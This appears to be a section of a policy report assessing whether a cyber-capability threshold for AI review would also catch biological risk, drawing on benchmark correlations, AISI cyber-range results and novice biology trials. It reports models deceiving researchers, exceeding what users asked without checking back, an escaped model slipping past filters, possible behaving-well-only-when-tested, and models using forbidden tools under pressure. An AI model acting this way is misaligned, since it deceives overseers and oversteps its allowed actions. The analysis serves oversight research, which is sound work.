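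OpenAI now favours checks much earlier than release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. A government could trigger a review whenever such a run starts or continues. This would have brought the September model under review before it escaped, though reviewers might still have missed the gap in the filters.

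### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day OpenAI published that proposal, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back for directions, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

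A cyber trigger would very likely have covered this model. Earlier in September, OpenAI had rated the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for hacking, and a successor would probably be at least as capable. The trigger might also have worked in time, since 30 days before an October release falls in September or early October. But the model's hacking ability was not the reason OpenAI cancelled it.

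Suppose two versions of a model each solve 80 of 100 hacking challenges. One asks for permission whenever a task leads outside the practice network, and the other continues without asking. Both get the same hacking score, but only the second is likely to attack a real company. CSIS also distinguishes dangerous capability from misalignment, and notes that a model can have either without the other.

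The best defence of a cyber trigger here is that hacking skill makes bad conduct more dangerous. A model that ignores its instructions but cannot break into anything could have done little at Hugging Face. It makes sense to look first at the models that are best at hacking, as long as someone then tests how they behave. The order would not have required officials to run such tests on GPT-6.1 Astra. The defence is also weaker for conduct that needs no hacking skill, such as lying to researchers.

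The cancellation shows that OpenAI's tests of conduct can catch a badly behaved model, but not how many such models they miss. Transformer noted that GPT-6 Astra was remarkably aware of being tested, which raised concerns that it was behaving well only to pass.

### The cases nobody hears about

Six cases are too few to estimate how often a cyber trigger would fail, and they are not a representative sample. All of them became public, and five involve OpenAI. OpenAI may have had more problems than other developers, or it may have disclosed more of them. Its disclosures may also be incomplete. Kahn reported that the research group Transluce had found evidence of a possible attempt by an OpenAI agent to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, and that OpenAI had not responded to questions about it.

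The sample probably overstates the share of incidents that a cyber trigger would cover. After the Mythos announcement in April, officials and journalists were watching hacking closely, so incidents involving good hackers were more likely to make the news. The sample may also understate how often the trigger would prompt a review in time, because if a review led a developer to fix a problem quietly before release, there would be no incident to report.

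None of the six cases shows what an unexamined biological danger would look like. Computer attacks leave traces. An outage exposed the early cheating at OpenAI, and unusual data transfers alerted AISI. Someone who gets a model's help with a pathogen may leave only a conversation that resembles ordinary research, and months of laboratory work could pass before anyone else noticed. The nearest example is the weakness in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which SecureBio found because a biology specialist was looking for it.

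## Statistical studies of whether abilities rise together

A cyber trigger can stand in for a biological one only if models that are good at hacking are usually good at biology too. Six incidents are too few to show whether this is true, but test scores for hundreds of models can help. Most standard tests, known as benchmarks, cover mathematics, programming, reasoning and general knowledge. Few cover hacking or biology, so much of the evidence is about whether AI abilities rise together in general.

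### Comparing two tests

The simplest tool is rank correlation. A researcher ranks the same models on two tests and compares the orders. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models rank, from best to worst, A, B, C, D, E on a coding test and C, A, B, D, E on a biology test. The rank correlation is then 0.7. The two weakest models are the same on both tests, but the best model at biology ranks third at coding.

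Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks in a set. It kept only benchmarks that shared at least five models with each of the others, which left 15 or 17 (its account gives both numbers). The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch then sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

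A model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. The true correlation between abilities may be higher than the measured 0.68, because every test is a noisy measure. If two tests of the same ability correlate at about 0.79 at most, the underlying abilities might correlate at roughly 0.68/0.79, or 0.86. This correction is rough, since two mathematics tests can measure different skills.

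None of the four categories is biology or hacking, though, so using 0.68 for those two domains means assuming they are related about as closely as, say, coding and mathematics.

### One large component and a small one

A table of pairwise correlations between dozens of tests is hard to read, but principal component analysis can summarise it. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If 20 tests were unrelated, each of these components would account for about 5 percent of the variation, but if the tests all measured the same thing, the first component would account for nearly all of it.

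Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounts for about half the variation in scores. All the benchmarks have positive and fairly similar weights in it, so it is close to an average of all the scores. A single dimension that accounts for this much of the variation is called a general factor.

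The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that rank high on it are good at long tasks involving computer use but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Epoch attributes the pattern to Anthropic's focus on coding and on models that act independently, which did not also produce exceptional mathematics.

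A large general factor could arise in two ways. In what Epoch calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch regards the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

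If the correlation between abilities is deep, the hacking test behind a cyber trigger will remain an indirect test of biology, but if it is contingent, the test works only while developers keep investing in both. A company that decided to sell mainly to drug makers could produce a model with excellent biology and ordinary hacking, and past correlations would not have predicted it. OpenAI's life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind-6, is a step in that direction, although nothing suggests that it is bad at hacking.

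### How the capability indexes work

Comparing hacking with biology across many models requires one score for each. Simple averages don't work, because models take different tests and some tests are much harder than others. Item response theory, which examiners developed for people, deals with this by placing the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty on the same scale. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, used this version for multiple-choice questions with four options:

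P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and 0.25 is the chance of guessing correctly. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 62.5 percent chance of answering correctly. The chance is 91 percent if its ability is two units above the difficulty, and 34 percent if it is two units below.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same idea for whole benchmarks. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Leaving guessing aside, the expected score is

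1 / (1 + e^−s(C − D))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1 (invented values), a model with a capability of 140 should score 50 percent, one at 150 should score 73 percent, and one at 160 should score 88 percent. In practice, Epoch starts with the scores and looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them all at once. It originally did this for about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests.

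Epoch AI's index uses arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which Epoch admits is too simple. Because of this assumption, the existence of the index is not evidence of a general factor. The better evidence is that predictions from this number are close to models' actual scores on most benchmarks.

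Epoch also calculates indexes for separate domains, including hacking. The hacking index, described in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Finding flaws is a different skill, and no unsaturated public benchmark measured it. Mythos Preview, the version announced in April, was far ahead at exploiting flaws, but its lead in finding them was less clear. In the heavily checked code of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A high score on a cyber index may therefore reveal little about a model's ability to find flaws, and even less about its abilities in biology.

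SecureBio calculates its Bio Capabilities Index with the method Epoch uses for its own index. SecureBio's index is part of a public dashboard that covers more than three years of models from nine companies.

### SecureBio's comparison of hacking and biology

SecureBio published a chart relating cyber and biological capabilities, and concluded that biology is likely to follow the same course as hacking. The chart is the most direct public comparison of the two domains, but the accompanying article gives no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to judge how often a model is strong in one domain and weak in the other. Two abilities can both improve year after year even if different models lead in each.

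SecureBio also says cyber abilities came first, with biology catching up. If that is right, a cyber trigger would work better than its correlation suggests, because models would already be over the cyber threshold by the time they became dangerous in biology. But the order depends on where each threshold is set, and by OpenAI's thresholds biology came first.

### What a cyber trigger would catch

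Suppose the cyber and biology scores of 1,000 models follow a bivariate normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.68, Epoch's figure for different categories of test. A trigger on the top 10 percent in cyber would cover 100 models. Of the top 100 models in biology, it would catch about 47 and miss about 53.

Picking models at random would have caught 10 of the 100, so the cyber test carries a good deal of information about biology. It is still a poor filter. The result depends on the correlation as follows:

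| Rank correlation between cyber and biology | Share of the top 10% in biology that the trigger catches | Share it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 10% | 90% |
| 0.50 | about a third | about two-thirds |
| 0.68 (Epoch, different categories) | 47% | 53% |
| 0.79 (Epoch, same category) | 57% | 43% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 30% |

Even with a correlation of 0.90, which most researchers would call very strong, the trigger misses three in ten of the models it should catch. Much of the correlation across the whole range of models comes from weak models being weak at everything, but a trigger has to sort models near the top, where the differences are small.

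Officials could lower the threshold. At a correlation of 0.68, a cyber trigger would need to cover about 400 of the 1,000 models to catch 90 of the 100 best in biology. The government would then have to examine four times as many models, most of them harmless, which is the trade-off described in Section 1.

The calculation leaves out how dangerous the models are. If a mid-ranked model can already help a novice make a pathogen, hundreds of models outside the top 100 matter as well. If no model can, missing 53 models does no harm. The calculation also assumes the cloud is oval. The overlap at the top will be larger than 47 percent if the very best models tend to be the best at everything, and smaller if leading developers specialise.

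### Models from different years

The correlation itself may be too high, because researchers usually pool models from several years. In a hypothetical example, models average 20 points on both a hacking test and a biology test in 2023, and 80 points on both in 2026. Within each year, the standard deviation on each test is 10 points and the two abilities are unrelated. Pooling equal numbers of models from both years still gives a correlation of 0.9, entirely because the later models are better at both.

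Officials deciding which of this month's models to examine need to know how strongly abilities correlate among models of about the same age. Epoch AI's benchmark data for one measure run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, a problem Epoch AI acknowledges.

To test how much of the pattern comes from scores rising over time, Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a straight line to scores against release dates for each of five benchmarks and analysed how far each of 19 models fell above or below the line. Removing the trend cut the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variation from 90 to 77 percent. So time explains part of the general factor, but apparently not most of it. However, the 19 models still ranged from fairly weak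 to among the best of their day, a wider range than a government would face when choosing among new frontier models.

Krakauer also split the models by period, using four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of variation in the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

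In the last period, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer sees signs that models are becoming more specialised. If hacking and biology were only as closely related as the tests in the last row, the trigger in the 1,000-model example would catch 28 of the top 100 models in biology instead of 47. But that row is based on four models, and a single unusual one could have produced the result. Krakauer calls the results provisional.

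Another of Krakauer's arguments for specialisation is weaker than it looks. After the general factor was removed, the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. But removing a common component to which five tests contribute almost equally produces an average of about −0.25, more or less regardless of what the models are like. The way the tests grouped is better evidence. Hard science questions grouped with competition mathematics, and simple arithmetic problems grouped with writing code.

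### How many factors?

Missing data make all of these results less certain. Only 42 percent of the cells in Krakauer's table of models and benchmarks contained a score. For its component analysis, Epoch filled the gaps in its data with estimates based on the five nearest neighbours, which probably makes the scores look more consistent than they are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that Epoch prioritizes frontier models and has patchier data on smaller ones. A high correlation between two benchmarks that share only five models means little, because two random orderings of five models have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time.

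Researchers also disagree about how many abilities lie behind the scores, partly because their methods rest on different assumptions. Epoch found one large component and perhaps a second. Krakauer found one across all the models, with hints of a second among the newest. Ilić and Gignac's earlier study of 591 models, which Krakauer cites, found a general factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variation.

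Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is often just the size of the model. Methods borrowed from psychology don't account for parameter count, because people have no equivalent, so the effect of size looks like general intelligence. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several separate abilities and fitted it to scores from a public leaderboard. The dominant factor disappeared, and the statistical model predicted results on unfamiliar tests better than the method computer scientists had been using.

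If Kearns is right, a hacking test identifies models that are good at biology mainly because it identifies large models. The test may therefore be less reliable for comparing frontier models, which are all large. Size would no longer separate the strong models from the weak ones, so any remaining link between hacking and biology would have to come from something else, such as similar training.

### Refusals

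Refusals can instead make abilities in biology and hacking look less related than they are. In April 2026, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and compared it with other models on questions about especially worrying human pathogens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had refused more than 90 percent of the questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had refused 35 percent. Both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered.

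Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets seven of the other ten right. Its score is 7 percent if refusals count as wrong answers and 70 percent if they are left out. The first method would make a model that is excellent at hacking but has strong biological safeguards look poor at biology. The second method can also mislead, because the ten questions the model answered may not be typical of the hundred.

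Even counting refusals is difficult. On some tasks, GPT-5.5 responded that it could not help but then provided much of the answer, presented as a safer alternative. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5's raw score on several tasks was higher than the share of attempts without a refusal.

A government can avoid most of the distortion from safeguards by testing a version of the model without them, as SecureBio has done with some OpenAI models. Researchers who rely on public scores usually can't, so a published correlation between hacking and biology scores partly reflects how strict each company's safeguards were in each domain.

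### General science and dangerous knowledge

Most biology and chemistry benchmarks measure knowledge of ordinary science. To test whether this predicts dangerous knowledge, Jin and colleagues gave 12 commercial models 3,773 multiple-choice questions, including 304 they identified as dealing with specific hazards. Eleven of the models scored lower on those 304 than on the full set. Across all 12, scores fell by an average of 3.8 percentage points, and the largest drop was 7.3.

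General scores therefore slightly overstate what models know about hazards, but they put the models in nearly the same order (the rank correlation was 0.93). This is reassuring for a trigger that compares models, though a few points could matter for one with a fixed threshold. Chemistry accounted for 265 of the 304 hazard questions, so the finding is weak evidence about pathogens.

Jin and colleagues also tested how well each model resisted a persistent attacker over five rounds of conversation, and how usable its dangerous answers were when it gave any. Knowledge was a much weaker guide to these results. The rank correlations among knowledge, resistance and usability were between about 0.33 and 0.56. Claude Opus 4 knew more chemistry than biology but resisted attacks better in biology, scoring 97 out of 100 there and 82 in chemistry. Only three of the 12 models resisted attacks better in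 the domain they knew more about.

Another AI model gave these scores. It ranked answers in roughly the same order as three human experts but gave much higher marks, so the comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers. Two models can contain equal knowledge about a danger but differ greatly in how easily a user can get at it, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Do harmful tendencies follow ability?

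The incidents of 2026 often depended on what a model was inclined to do. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measured this separately from ability. The researchers gave 12 models tasks, each with two simulated tools for completing it, one safe and one forbidden. The safe tool always failed with an error. Messages then put the model under growing pressure, such as a closer deadline or a threatened loss of money, and the researchers recorded whether it used the forbidden tool. The 5,874 tasks covered hacking, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which includes a model copying itself or acquiring resources.

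On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 47 percent of cases under pressure and 19 percent without pressure. Under pressure, OpenAI's o3 used it in 10.5 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79 percent, although both were among the strongest models tested. The correlation between this tendency and general ability was only about 0.10, with ability measured by a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers.

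With 12 models, that figure is very imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. But the gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still shows that an ability score can't replace a test of conduct.

Sehwag and colleagues emphasise that weaknesses differ by domain. OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 4 percent of biology tasks and 31 percent of hacking tasks. In their data, though, a model that behaves badly in one domain also tends to behave badly in others. For 11 of the models, the rank correlation between misuse in hacking and misuse in biology, calculated from their figures, is about 0.9. If that holds for newer models, testing conduct in hacking would be a fairly good way to identify which models behave worst in biology, but it would not reliably predict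 how often they misbehave there.

### Late instead of never

The 1,000-model example uses a relative threshold, which covers the top 10 percent of models. If the threshold is instead fixed and models improve quickly, a model that is dangerous in biology but just under the cyber threshold is not covered, but its successors will be better at hacking, and one of them will cross the threshold within months.

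Suppose a fixed cyber threshold of 160 triggers review, and a company's models gain two points a month. If the company releases a model that scores 146 on cyber but is already dangerous in biology, its models will not reach the threshold for another seven months. Until then, nobody is required to examine them.

Delays of this size are realistic. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A model could presumably be similarly far ahead in biology. A rule that copied OpenAI's High threshold for cyber would have first applied about seven months after the company turned on its High safeguards for biology.

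How much a delay matters depends on the danger. A company can withdraw a model or add safeguards once a review finds a problem, so a few months' exposure may do little harm. But nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded its files, and someone who has obtained instructions for making a pathogen keeps them. The model that escaped review may also stay on sale after its successor has been reviewed.

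The argument for delay fails if the threshold rises as models improve. Executive Order 14409 lets agencies update the threshold, and they have good reason to, because a fixed one would eventually cover almost every new model. If they raise it in step with the frontier, the cyber trigger will again cover only the models best at hacking at the time, and a developer whose models are always better at biology than at hacking could stay below it indefinitely.

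### Specialised biological models

All of these studies cover general-purpose models, because only those can take the tests. A specialised model such as the DNA model in Section 3 can't take a hacking test, so it has no hacking score to correlate with other scores, and no later version of it will cross a cyber threshold.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database of 1,196 such models. Most are presumably harmless, since predicting a protein's shape, for example, falls short of building a weapon. But neither a hacking test nor a general index would identify the dangerous ones. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on Epoch AI's general index despite being very capable in its own field.

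A general model can also make a specialised one easier to use. SecureBio tests whether general models can operate biological tools, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 3, in a protein-design project. GPT-5.5 understood the tools well, but it refused so many of the tasks that SecureBio could not draw firm conclusions about its performance. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, argues that such combinations may create greater risks than either kind of system presents alone. A cyber trigger might well cover the general model, but officials would see the added risk only if they tested the model with the biological tools.

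## Experiments on real-world danger and on separating domains

A high test score doesn't necessarily mean a model is dangerous in practice, since a model can top a biology test and still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory. Correlations between test scores also describe only the models developers have built so far, and a developer could try to build one that is strong in hacking and weak in biology, or the reverse. Researchers have run experiments on both issues.

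### A network with no planted way in

The British institute AISI tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that experts build for a model to attack. AISI's earlier ranges contained a deliberate chain of weaknesses and had no active defenders. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of them, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI expected Mythos to do better with a larger computing budget.

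AISI has since built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its design, and nobody planted a way in. Each model had to take control of the research part of the network and work out for itself how to do it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models:

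| Model | OpenAI's cyber rating | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Headlines such as Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) presumably refer to the fastest run. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the institute said the speed of progress had surprised it.

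The twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, since a model that succeeded 75 percent of the time on this network would do that only about 3 percent of the time. It is less certain how the model would perform on other networks, because every run used the same one.

The results match OpenAI's ratings, and AISI regards them as support for the two Critical ones. Section 4 describes two routes to a Critical rating. Zero Energy is fairly good evidence for the route that involves a new kind of attack, because the models did their own security research and built or repaired tools as they went. It is weaker evidence for the route that involves unknown flaws in many real systems.

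### Between the test and a real attack

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance. The network had automated protection software but no security staff to notice an attack and respond. Zorz lists other ways the test was easier than intended or than real life. One Windows protection did not work well in the simulation, so AISI turned it off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines.

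Other limitations could make the models look weaker than they are. AISI thought that better tools, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. It tested only what the models could do alone and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

The absence of defenders may matter most. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on sets of short challenges. Astra's average success rate was 100 percent in simulated network attacks, against 94 percent for Sol, and 100 percent in finding and exploiting flaws, against 85 percent. In evasion, which presumably means avoiding detection, Astra averaged 52 percent and Sol 51 percent. If evasion does mean that, Astra was better than Sol at breaking in but hardly better at going unnoticed, and a test on an unmonitored network measures only the ability to break in. Irregular still concluded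 that attackers could use Astra to pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

A threshold also depends heavily on the choice of test. Sol scored only six points below Astra on Irregular's simulated network attacks, but it failed Zero Energy every time. An official would treat the two models alike if they used the network attacks, but could easily put a threshold between them if they used Zero Energy.

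What a model can do also depends on the software around it. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network. At first only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness, a program that gives a model tools and organises its work, then closed the gap. If officials test a model without a harness, they may rate it below a threshold that attackers could push it past for very little money.

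Results from tests without safeguards also give some warning about open models, because users can remove their safeguards. Using evidence up to February 2026, AISI found that open models were less far behind the best closed models at hacking than in 2025, when they trailed by 6 to 10 months. It cautioned that this did not show whether open models would match the later jumps in ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

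Despite these caveats, the argument from a cyber test to a real danger is short, because both involve the same activity. The model breaks into a network in the test, and the worry is that it will do the same outside it. People can still argue about how much harder a real network is to break into.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biology tests for AI usually consist of questions, but the worry is about what a person could do with the answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps with the physical work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together modelled virus production, using a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols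 or technical instruction.

The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each had come from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), so the measured uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points. This estimate is very rough because so few people finished. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 percent, AI could have cut it to under 2 percent or raised it to about 17 percent.

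The AI group did better on less demanding measures. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached each step but one. In an analysis not planned in advance, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, included no benefit.

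Records of people's conversations with the models help explain the weak result. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in a task involving DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that a novice would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A manual skill is probably easier to learn by watching someone do it than by reading about it.

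### The same generation of models at a computer

In a second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, all done at a computer. Some problems took up to 13 hours. People who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

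This study was only partly randomised. Forty-seven participants with technical backgrounds were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, while the other ten alternated between the two from task to task. A few participants also found some of the questions online. But these flaws alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

Novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four task sets that both groups attempted. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favors the novices if they took longer. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices ignored or spoiled some of the models' good answers.

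Both studies used models from about mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The difference between a fourfold gain and no clear gain is therefore probably due more to the tasks than to the models, although the participants and measures of success also differed. A trigger based on written biology tests measures something closer to what Zhang and colleagues studied, but the public is in danger only if someone can also do the laboratory work.

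### Would newer models do better?

The laboratory trial may be out of date. It ended in August 2025, and participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Later models may make fewer of the mistakes with DNA sequences that held participants back, and Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology assistants that already make fewer. People are also learning to use AI better. In the trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem.

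The trial may have been too short. The AI group was ahead at nearly every step, so more of them might have finished if they had been given more than eight weeks. The trial was also too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

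I find the argument about newer models plausible but weaker than it first looks.

Zhang and colleagues note that 2025's best reasoning model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of practical troubleshooting. People in the laboratory trial had models at least as recent, but these did not produce a clear benefit in the laboratory. Even higher scores in 2026 are therefore not strong evidence that a new trial would end differently. A model that corrects a specific weakness, such as the DNA errors, would be a better reason to expect a change.

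The trial also made the work easier than it would be in reality. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the tasks were separate and partly simplified. On the other hand, all the participants were novices. Someone with a year or two of training could recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, and might gain much more from the same model.

A larger trial with current models would help settle this, but it would be slow. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as before. The 2025 trial used more than 22,000 hours of participants' time, and the results appeared six months after it ended. By contrast, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 in total, based on the median cost per run. Building the network was surely expensive,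 but AISI can reuse it on the next model.

Officials can therefore get fairly direct evidence about hacking within weeks of a model's completion, while direct evidence about biology is likely to arrive after developers have replaced the models tested. If a government waits for a trial to show clear uplift before it sets a biological trigger, people may have been using dangerous models for months. Written tests would let it act in time but would probably catch some harmless models.

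OpenAI chose to turn on its High safeguards for biology in July 2025, before the laboratory trial had finished. The trial does not show that this was a mistake, because its results are compatible both with no benefit from AI and with AI more than doubling the number of novices who succeed.

### Removing biology from the training data

A language model learns most of its facts from text, so a developer can try to keep it from learning about a subject by deleting the relevant documents before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with hazardous biology, training several models from scratch that differed only in their training data. One was trained on the unfiltered data. For others, a filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, then either removed them or passed them to a small AI classifier for a further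 check.

The researchers then used two formats to ask the model about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. In one, the model chose from four options. In the other, it judged each answer without seeing the rest, which makes it harder to guess from the wording. The general score is an average of four tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

| Training data | Hazard-related biology, four options | Hazard-related biology, answers judged separately | General score |
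|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier's second opinion late in training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Random guessing should score 25 percent on the first format. Filtering removed between two-fifths and half of the model's score above chance on that format, and nearly all of it on the second. The general score barely changed, and filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

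These were small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, and even the unfiltered one was weak by current standards. Multiple-choice questions also measure knowledge, not the ability to guide someone through an experiment. The results show that hazardous biology can be separated from general knowledge at this scale, but filtering might work less well on a frontier model that can infer the missing facts.

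Larger models may not be harder to filter, though. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the data and trained models of five sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. Filtering lowered performance on viral proteins, more so in larger models, and barely changed performance on other proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much for other proteins. The 36 percent figure is uncertain, with an interval of 13 to 60 percent, and most of the loss came from a single family of viruses.

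Developers can also leave the knowledge in the model and control its use. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes marking hazardous sentences during training so that the model learns them but refuses to repeat them. These models kept 93 percent of their original score on a general test but did badly on a test of hazardous knowledge. A low score after filtering suggests that the model lacks the knowledge, but these models still have it.

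### How long the ignorance lasts

None of these methods is permanent. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering resisted further training much better than safeguards that developers add afterwards, but they considered the protection modest in absolute terms. Their filtered models could also use hazardous information given to them, for example by a search tool. Maiwald and colleagues found that retraining on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance with modest resources, though larger models required more.

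A filtered model may also contain more information than its answers suggest. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a genome model still held usable information about the viruses its developers had excluded from its training data.

This matters most for open models. If a company keeps its model on its own servers, outsiders cannot retrain it, and filtering may work well alongside other safeguards. Once people can download the files, officials can learn from a low biology score only what the model can do before someone changes it.

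### What separation does to a cyber trigger

If every developer in the 1,000-model example from Section 6 removed hazardous biology from its training data, hacking scores would probably change little. A cyber trigger would therefore still cover about the same 100 models, but few of them would be dangerous in biology, at least until someone retrained them. Officials who took a high hacking score as a sign of biological danger would be wrong much more often, and would spend time examining models that were harmless in that respect.

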